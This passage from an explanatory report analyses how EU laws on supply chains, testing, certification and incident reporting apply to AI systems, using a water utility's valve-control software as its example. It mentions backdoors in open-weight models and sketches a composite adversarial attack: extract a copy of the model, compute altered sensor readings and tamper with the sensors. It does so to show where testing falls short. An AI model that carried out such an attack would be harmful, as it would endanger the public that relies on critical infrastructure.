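The next three provisions concern models and components that are poorly documented or secured. An operator that chooses one must justify the decision in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier exists, and share the justification with end-users. Developers and operators must also assess the risk and add protective measures. These requirements are a sensible way to discourage teams from downloading an unknown model just because it scored well in a test. They would not have prevented the LiteLLM attack, since LiteLLM and Trivy were both well-known tools that many organisations had good reason to trust.

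The system operator also has a duty to justify the choice. In the water example, the software company chose the open-weight model, but the utility operates the system. Because the utility knows much less about the model than the company does, it could reasonably require an explanation from the company in their contract.

Developers and operators must also repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use. This protects them against a supplier's exaggerated test results and could reveal that a file does not contain the model described. It is unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless the evaluation includes the trigger.

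The last provision requires operators to tell end-users before updating a model, so staff at the utility would know why the software had started to react differently to a fall in pressure.

For every external component, Principle 2 adds due diligence and a security risk assessment that includes AI-specific risks. Companies must also carry out due diligence on external providers, but the standard only recommends ("should") that they ensure those providers follow it. The standard requires an asset inventory but not a bill of materials, though its references for Principle 7 include a page on bills of materials by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

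A cross-reference also seems to be wrong. The provision on checking data refers readers to the infrastructure clause "for relevant provisions for open source", but that clause contains none. The correct reference may be the supply-chain clause.

### Direct suppliers under NIS2

Article 21 of NIS2 requires organisations to vet their direct suppliers and service providers, including the overall quality of their products.

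The limit to direct suppliers matters a great deal for software. If the utility buys the pressure software, the software company is its direct supplier, but LiteLLM would not be if it had come with one of the company's packages. The utility could ask the company how it checks packages, but could not realistically assess several hundred itself. The limit is therefore reasonable, but it makes the utility dependent on the company's answer.

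The implementing regulation for cloud and data-centre providers requires their contracts with suppliers to cover, where appropriate, subjects such as security requirements, incident notification, vulnerability handling, audits and subcontractors. Providers must also keep an up-to-date list of their direct suppliers and what each one supplies. These rules fit companies that sell servers or software support better than volunteers who maintain free packages, because the volunteers usually have no contract with the provider and no duty to accept an audit.

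Article 22 addresses risks that one organisation can't assess alone. The NIS Cooperation Group, in which member states work with the Commission and ENISA, can assess the supply chain for a critical technology across the EU. The assessment can include non-technical risks, such as a foreign government's influence over a supplier. Organisations must take the results into account under Article 21, but the assessment does not itself ban suppliers. For example, an assessment of AI chips could lead a data centre operator to plan for losing its main supplier.

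### Components and updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires software companies, as manufacturers, to exercise due diligence when they integrate components from others, including free components from volunteers, so that these do not compromise the security of the product. A company that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer, fix the problem in its own product, and share any fix it has written for the component. Sharing fixes helps small open-source projects that lack the staff to write them.

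The company must draw up a software bill of materials in a common machine-readable format. It does not have to publish the list, but authorities can demand it. The list must cover at least the top-level components, so a compliant list could omit a compromised package two levels down. A company that already uses lock files knows about those packages and has little reason to leave them out.

It is less clear whether the list must include the open-weight model. The Act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system. A model's weights are numbers that do nothing without other software, although a company integrates them much as it would a software package. Training data is even less likely to count, because it is normally not part of the finished product. The Commission can specify the lists' format and contents, and could use that power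 to settle at least the question about models.

Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally free of charge. The period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Buyers must be able to see when support ends. A utility may well use pressure software for 15 years, so a five-year support period would be hard to justify. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years or until the support period ends, whichever is later.

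These duties are difficult to apply to a model. Removing a backdoor may require retraining, whereas an ordinary bug may need only a few new lines of code. If the developer of the open-weight model has moved on to newer models, the company has to repair or replace the old one itself. It must do so without delay, in proportion to the risk, and then check that the new version still controls the pumps safely.

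Open-source software is outside the Act unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A researcher who shares a package for free has no duties as a manufacturer, but a company that sells a product containing the package does. Lighter rules apply to "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide sustained support for software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities, but they cannot be fined under the Act. Hosting software in an open repository does not alone count as supplying it on the market, so a site such as PyPI is not responsible for every package it hosts.

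This division spares people who earn nothing from their work. A company that makes money from a free package can better afford to check it. However, thousands of companies may each check the same popular package superficially, while nobody pays for one thorough examination. The Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software, which could reduce the duplication.

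The first European Standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026. It sets out general principles for managing a product's cybersecurity from design to the end of its life, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It also covers remote data processing that supports a product's function, such as cloud storage for a connected camera's recordings.

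The Commission requested standards from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in February 2025, and over 30 are in preparation. Standards for particular types of product will add more detailed requirements. The general standard helps the software company organise its work, but does not specify how to check an open-weight model for a backdoor. The general standard also gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

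### The proposed rules on high-risk suppliers

A supplier can follow good security practices and still be under pressure from its government. On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2, partly to deal with this risk. The rules would cover organisations in the 18 sectors of NIS2. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes the main steps:

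1. An EU-level risk assessment examines a supply chain. The Commission or at least three member states could request one, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).
2. The Commission identifies "key ICT assets". These could be systems with sensitive functions, systems whose failure could cause serious disruption or data theft, or systems that depend on too few suppliers.
3. If a country poses serious and structural non-technical risks, the Commission can designate it, and suppliers under its control count as high-risk. Signs of such risks include a lack of effective courts, hacking by groups based in the country, and laws that require companies to report vulnerabilities early to the authorities.
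4. The Commission can ban particular types of organisation from using high-risk suppliers' components in key assets. It can also impose milder measures, such as outside audits, limits on data transfers or a duty to use several suppliers.

High-risk suppliers would also lose access to European standardisation work, security certification, and public contracts for components of key assets. The most serious violations could lead to fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

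The proposal is stricter for telecoms networks because it already defines their key assets and requires operators to remove high-risk components. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months from publication of the list of suppliers. The Commission would set the deadlines for fixed and satellite networks later. EU governments want a more flexible deadline for mobile networks, depending on the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

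For AI infrastructure, the effect would depend on which assets the Commission identified as key. These could include the servers or network equipment in a large data centre, and a ban might then force the operator to replace them. It is unclear whether the rules could cover an open-weight model from a high-risk supplier. A company can run a downloaded model on its own machines without any connection to the supplier, so the supplier could not shut it down remotely, but it could have planted a backdoor before release.

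In late November 2026, EU governments reportedly dropped the plan to designate countries. Le Monde Informatique and Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, both cite the news outlet Politico, which reported that governments feared economic retaliation from Beijing. The EU would instead assess individual companies and could ban or remove their equipment, so the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei could still face restrictions.

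Supporters of tough rules worry about sabotage and espionage. According to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the framework would let the EU and its member states identify and reduce these risks together, while considering economic effects and market supply. Technical tests can't fully replace such rules, because a supplier can alter a product with an update after it passes. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the governments' retreat and suggested that the EU could lose geopolitical influence if it does not name its adversaries.

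Opponents object to the cost and to the broad powers the Commission would gain. The chief executives of 17 European telecoms operators warned that removing equipment could divert money from 5G and 6G networks and disrupt services, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). A study by SEO Amsterdam Economics estimated first-year losses for Dutch businesses at €290 million to €2.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026).

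These sources have interests of their own. The operators would have to pay for the new equipment, the Netherlands China Business Council commissioned the study, and both reports come from Chinese state media. The study's highest estimate is also more than seven times its lowest. The costs can still be real, and the study left some out, such as changes to existing systems and production processes.

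The Dutch government's objection is stronger because it does not rely on these estimates. In a letter to parliament in June, the justice and security minister, David van Weel, said the criteria and procedures for designating countries and suppliers were not clear and detailed enough. A company facing exclusion from much of the European market should be able to see what it would have to change, but if its whole country is designated, there might be nothing it can change.

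Assessing companies one by one answers part of that objection, but it is slower. If the main danger is a law that binds every company in a country, the EU would have to establish the same risk again for each supplier. It will assess large suppliers such as Huawei anyway, but it might overlook a small manufacturer of data-centre parts, which could sell to many operators before anyone assessed it.

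Neither approach would have stopped the attack on Trivy, in which criminals abused a supplier that even the Commission trusted. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the final text, so they could restore the designation of countries.

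## Testing, certification and incident reporting

Before the software company in the water example can sell its pressure software, it has to show that an attacker could not easily make the model close the wrong valve. In most cases the company runs the tests and judges the results itself, so the utility depends on how the company designed the tests and what it counted as a pass.

### The tests in prEN 18282

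Clause 11 of CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, covers testing in about four pages. It includes tests for poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model or algorithm exploitation", as well as "composite and red-team testing".

Exploitation tests would presumably look for weaknesses in a model's design or files. They might cover what the draft calls a "model deserialization attack", in which a model file, such as a malicious pickle file, runs code.

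Composite tests combine several attacks. An attacker could query the pressure software until they had enough answers to train a copy, use the copy to work out altered readings, and then open two street cabinets to apply them. The system might pass a separate test of each step, because the queries stay below the rate limit and the readings stay within their normal range. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker and choose their own methods, can find attacks that a fixed list of tests misses. Another team might find different ones, so the result is hard to repeat.

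The draft also has a clause on what the tester assumes the attacker knows. A black-box tester can only send inputs and see outputs, while a white-box tester has the weights and can calculate which small change in the readings would move the output furthest. Software that passes a black-box test may fail a white-box test, so a black-box test alone would be weak evidence that software based on an open-weight model can withstand an attack.

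Certain events trigger new tests. For the pressure software, sensible triggers would include retraining, a new type of sensor, a component update and news of a new attack. The AI Act separately requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes that a continuously learning system makes after sale do not count if the provider planned for them in the first assessment. The company could therefore announce monthly retraining in advance and never repeat the legal procedure, even though one month's model might be much easier to fool than the last. Retesting under the standard would then be the main protection.

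### Turning a requirement into a pass mark

The draft's clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with two other clauses on testing and the start of the chapter on documentation, so it can hardly go into much detail. ETSI's EN 304 223 requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks but sets no threshold. The company could turn that requirement into a test as follows:

1. It defines failure as the software closing a valve that should stay open.
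2. It describes the attacker, who can alter the readings of two sensors by up to 2%, has the original open-weight model, and can try 1,000 variations in each situation.
3. It draws situations at random from a year of pressure records that it kept out of training.
4. It runs the attack in each situation and records whether any variation causes a failure.
5. The software passes if the attack fails in all of 299 situations.

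The number 299 follows from the level of certainty the company wants. If the attack could succeed in 1% of all situations, the chance of drawing 299 without a single success would be

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

A pass therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that this attack works in fewer than 1% of situations. If the company wanted to allow one failure, it would need 473 situations to support the same claim.

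The claim covers only the attack described in step 2, and even 1% may be too high. If the software makes a decision every minute, about 14 of its 1,440 daily decisions could be vulnerable, and an attacker can wait for one of them. The company should therefore add a second criterion, for example that the fixed limits on valve movement keep the pressure safe in every trial, even when the attack makes the model err.

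### ETSI's assessment method

TS 104 216 is meant to give assessors a common way to check conformity with EN 304 223. It was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. ETSI's technical report *Security Testing of AI* (2024) covers test methods, but reports of this type set no requirements.

ETSI's earlier specification for connected consumer devices, TS 103 701, is a useful template. The manufacturer declares which provisions its product meets and gives the tester the technical details. For each provision, the tester checks whether the design as described would meet it and whether the product matches the description. For access control, the tester would check whether the company's permission rules are sound, then log in as a contractor and try to open the model weights.

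This approach works well for permissions, update policies and inventories, but less well where the standard has no threshold, as with adversarial attacks. An assessment method can require the company to state a threshold, but a method that set its own would in effect add a requirement to the standard.

### Who may assess the product

A notified body is an outside assessor for EU product law. It is usually a private organisation that a national authority has approved and reported to the Commission. The table shows when a provider needs one.

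| Product | Check before sale |
|---|---|
| Pressure software for a water utility, under the AI Act | The provider assesses it |
| AI that identifies people at a distance by their faces | The provider may assess it if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body must |
| Tumour detector sold as a medical device | Normally a notified body, under the medical-device procedure |
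| Ordinary digital product under the Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer assesses it |
| "Important" product of class I, such as a password manager | The manufacturer may assess it if it has fully applied harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable EU certification scheme; otherwise an outside body must |
| "Important" product of class II, such as a firewall | An outside body, or an EU certification scheme |
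| "Critical" product, such as a smartcard | An EU certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

Because of the second row, the delay to prEN 18282 affects some providers more than others. Without a cited standard for cybersecurity, a company that sells facial identification would seem to need a notified body even if it followed every existing standard.

Under internal control, the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process matches the documentation. A notified body can also examine the training data, require further tests or run them itself, and, if other means are not enough, get access to the trained model. Its certificates are valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in regulated products.

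Self-assessment is cheaper, and a company knows its own software better than an outside assessor would. But a company that has spent two years on a product has a strong reason to choose test attacks that the product can survive. The EU accepted that risk for water, gas and electricity, where a failure could harm thousands of people, but not for facial identification where no standards are applied. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, although there may have been too few qualified assessors to check everything.

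### How ENISA's certification schemes work

Certification under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 is separate from these procedures and normally voluntary. The Commission, or in some cases the group of national certification authorities, asks ENISA to draft a scheme. ENISA does so with a working group of experts and consults the public. The national authorities give an opinion, and the Commission adopts the scheme as an implementing regulation.

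At the "basic" assurance level, an assessor at least reviews the technical documentation, and a scheme may let manufacturers assess themselves. At "substantial", the assessor also looks for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests whether the security functions work. At "high", testers also try to break in using the methods of skilled attackers.

The EUCC, the first scheme to take effect, covers hardware and software products such as chips and smartcards. It builds on the Common Criteria, an international method in which the manufacturer states what the product protects and against whom, and a laboratory tests the product against that statement. The EUCC offers only the two higher assurance levels, and its certificates normally last up to five years.

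The EUCC would suit a security chip in an AI server, but it fits an AI model poorly. A laboratory examines one version of a product in a defined configuration, whereas a company may retrain its model every month. The scheme has procedures for updates and patches, but retraining can change how the model responds to any input, while an ordinary patch changes a few functions.

The EU still has no certification scheme for AI. ENISA said in early 2024 that it was working on a feasibility study of certification requirements for AI, but the Commission had apparently not requested a scheme by early December 2026.

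Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a certificate for a high-risk system would give a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirements it covers, but only once the scheme's reference appeared in the Official Journal. A manufacturer's own statement of conformity would have the same effect if the scheme allowed self-assessment.

### The proposed reform and a larger ENISA

Certification schemes have been slow to take effect. Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed, including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports complaints from governments and industry that only one in five requested schemes had come into force. The Commission's proposal of 20 January 2026 would allow schemes to be developed within 12 months by default, according to the European Parliament.

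The history of the EUCC suggests that a drafting deadline alone would not help much, because most of the delay came after ENISA had written a full draft. The Commission requested the scheme in 2019, and ENISA's candidate version, *Cybersecurity Certification* (2020), is dated 1 July 2020. The Commission did not adopt the scheme until January 2024, and it became applicable in February 2025. For cloud services, the main obstacle was a political dispute over foreign law, which the proposal tries to avoid by limiting certification to technical criteria.

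That limit could affect existing national schemes, which would lose their effect where an EU scheme covers the same subject. Clifford Chance warns that these could include France's SecNumCloud, which has ownership rules. France might then be reluctant to support an EU cloud scheme unless another law, such as the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, preserved similar protection.

The proposal would also allow an organisation to certify its overall security, not just a product or service. Member states could require organisations covered by NIS2 to get this certification, and those organisations could use it to show that they manage their risks properly. For a cloud provider with customers in many countries, one certificate could replace several audits. Like a general ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, it would provide little evidence about any particular AI model.

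ENISA would have to plan how to maintain each scheme. Each scheme would be evaluated at least every four years, and the Commission could revise or withdraw an outdated one, as Inside Privacy explains. An AI scheme would need a faster way than that to update its list of tests, since a scheme written in late 2022 would have predated most of the research on attacks against chatbots. One possible route is the proposal's separate process in which ENISA drafts technical specifications for schemes and can restrict access to sensitive specifications.

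The agency would become more operational, issuing early alerts, running a helpdesk for organisations hit by ransomware, offering vulnerability management services, and operating a reserve of private companies that can help during major incidents. It would also maintain the EU's vulnerability database and run schemes that attest people's cybersecurity skills. The European Parliament puts the estimated budget at €341 million for 2028 to 2034, or about €49 million a year, 81.5% more than in 2025. Some of the money would come from fees, including those for maintaining certification schemes.

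The Parliament's summary also mentions a forecast that businesses will save up to €14.6 billion. These savings depend on schemes being ready and authorities accepting them.

### Who must report what, and when

Tests and certificates do not prevent every attack, so four EU laws require incident reports. In the table, "CSIRT" means a national computer security incident response team.

| Law and reporting party | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
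|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2: organisations in general, such as the water utility | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that | National CSIRT or authority |
| NIS2: cloud providers | Total outage of more than 30 minutes; limited availability for over an hour for more than 5% of EU users or 1 million, whichever is smaller; data compromised by suspected malicious action, or for that many users from any cause; direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is lower | As above | As above, normally in the country of main establishment |
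| Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers | A vulnerability in the product that someone is actively exploiting | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | CSIRT and ENISA, through one platform |
| Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers | A severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report a month after the 72-hour notification | As above |
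| AI Act: providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| AI Act: developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
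| GDPR: whoever controls the personal data | A breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours where feasible | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high |

The cloud row omits some reporting triggers, including the theft of trade secrets, which could cover a customer's model weights, and unauthorised access that could cause severe disruption. Data-centre operators face a stricter rule on outages and must report any complete outage of a service, however short. They must also report when an intruder gains physical access to the building.

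The voluntary Code of Practice sets fixed reporting deadlines for developers of the largest models, in place of "without undue delay". A signatory has five days to send its first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption.

The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems depends on whether an incident causes harm, not on whether there was an attack. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to get into the cloud store of a company that makes valve-control software, copies household meter data and alters the pressure readings stored with it. Engineers notice both after the software has gone on sale but before any valve moves wrongly. The company would probably have to report the copying under the GDPR. It may also have to report the altered readings under the Cyber Resilience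 Act, which counts an incident as severe if it could impair a product's ability to protect important functions. The AI Act would probably not require a report, because nobody has suffered harm.

Reporting rules are harder to apply to a backdoor in a downloaded model. If nobody has used the trigger, there may be no active exploitation, and if the company cannot tell how the backdoor got there, it may doubt whether an incident has occurred. Yet a warning would be most useful at this point to other companies that built on the same model. The Cyber Resilience Act would still require the company to tell whoever maintains the component, if a model counts as a component. Companies can also report voluntarily, but many will prefer not to disclose a problem when the law does not require it.

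As deployer, the utility has a separate duty to report any serious incident it identifies. It must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. For Annex III systems, these AI Act duties will take practical effect from 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply.

### One entry point, or 27

A company with a single security problem may have to fill in several forms when its engineers are busiest. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Alston & Bird, organisations would use harmonised templates to send their reports to one platform run by ENISA. The platform would cover NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, and the EU laws on critical entities and electronic identification, and would take account of the existing platform under the Cyber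 Resilience Act.

The proposal would change where organisations report incidents under NIS2. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the portal would forward each report to the right national body, while the triggers, contents and deadlines for reporting would stay the same. A severe incident reported under the Cyber Resilience Act would also count as reported under NIS2, which would remove some duplication.

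The GDPR's reporting rules would change more. Organisations would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. This would spare companies many reports about misdirected e-mails, but authorities would have less evidence of small leaks that together point to a fault in one widely used product.

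*Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, asked the Commission to go further, with a single template, consistent deadlines, and the inclusion of the AI Act. Leaving out the AI Act would be awkward for the company in the water example, which might report a falsified sensor reading through the portal and the resulting burst main separately.

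Several governments objected to the portal itself. ENISA had presented possible designs at a workshop in February 2026, and the Commission concluded that meeting different national needs was technically possible, according to Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). A month later, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued jointly in Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) that an EU-level entry point would add complexity.

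The Council's negotiating position of 21 October 2026 gave the governments most of what they wanted. Each member state would have its own national entry point, supported by an EU-level information point and rules for more harmonised and cross-border notification, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the Council would also extend deadlines and change which data breaches organisations must notify. These proposals have not yet changed anyone's duties, and negotiations with the European Parliament can start only once its members have agreed their own position.

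A national entry point would suit the water utility, which operates in one country and needs help from a team that knows its network. It would also avoid storing reports of unrepaired weaknesses from all over Europe in one place, where one breach could expose them. The breach of the Commission's cloud in March 2026 shows that this risk is realistic. However, companies with subsidiaries or incidents in several countries could still have to use several portals. A common template and common deadlines would probably save them more work than a single portal would.

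### Evidence on compliance and effects

For its *NIS Investments* report of November 2024, ENISA surveyed 1,350 organisations across all member states in the highly critical NIS2 sectors and manufacturing. Information security accounted for 9% of their IT spending, up 1.9 percentage points from the previous survey. Most (89%) expected to need more cybersecurity staff to comply with NIS2.

These figures show that organisations were spending more and felt understaffed, but not that they became safer, because a company can spend its budget on documents for auditors or on equipment nobody monitors. The organisations also assessed themselves, and most member states had not yet finished their national NIS2 laws, so the survey measures preparation more than compliance.

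ENISA's *Threat Landscape* report of October 2025 covers 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025. Of these, 77% were attempts to overload websites or services with traffic. Political activists carried out most of these attempts, and only 2% of the activists' attacks disrupted a service. About 60% of intrusions began with phishing and 21.3% with the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

This suggests that basic measures such as strong authentication and quick updates still deserve a large share of an AI company's security budget. It is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because nobody can count undetected backdoors.

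The number of reports is also a poor measure of whether a law works, because it depends on three things:

reports = incidents × share detected × share of those reported

Incident reports can increase even when security improves. Suppose better security cuts incidents from 300 to 200 a year, while better monitoring doubles the share that companies detect, from 30% to 60%. If companies report every incident they detect, the number of reports rises from 90 to 120. The new reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act could have a similar effect, since they began only in September 2026.

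Data on certification and incidents is scarce, and one of the best-known figures comes from outside the EU. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, updates, user access and malware protection. The British government says organisations with these controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims.

The difference is large enough to take seriously, and certification could plausibly contribute to it, because simple attacks often rely on missing updates or weak access controls. But organisations that choose to get certified may already have been more careful, and some may be less attractive targets, so the figure can't show how many claims certification itself prevented. None of the five controls deals with training data or adversarial examples, so a hospital can't use the result to judge whether a certified AI model would be safer.

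EU countries brought NIS2 into national law at different times, so researchers could estimate its effects by comparing similar organisations in countries that did so early and late, before and after each law took effect. They would need a measure that does not depend on the new reporting duties, such as insurance claims or independently recorded outages. This comparison would cover the general security of networks and services. To test AI-specific measures more directly, researchers could run the same attacks against systems that follow prEN 18282 and comparable systems that do not, once finished products are available.
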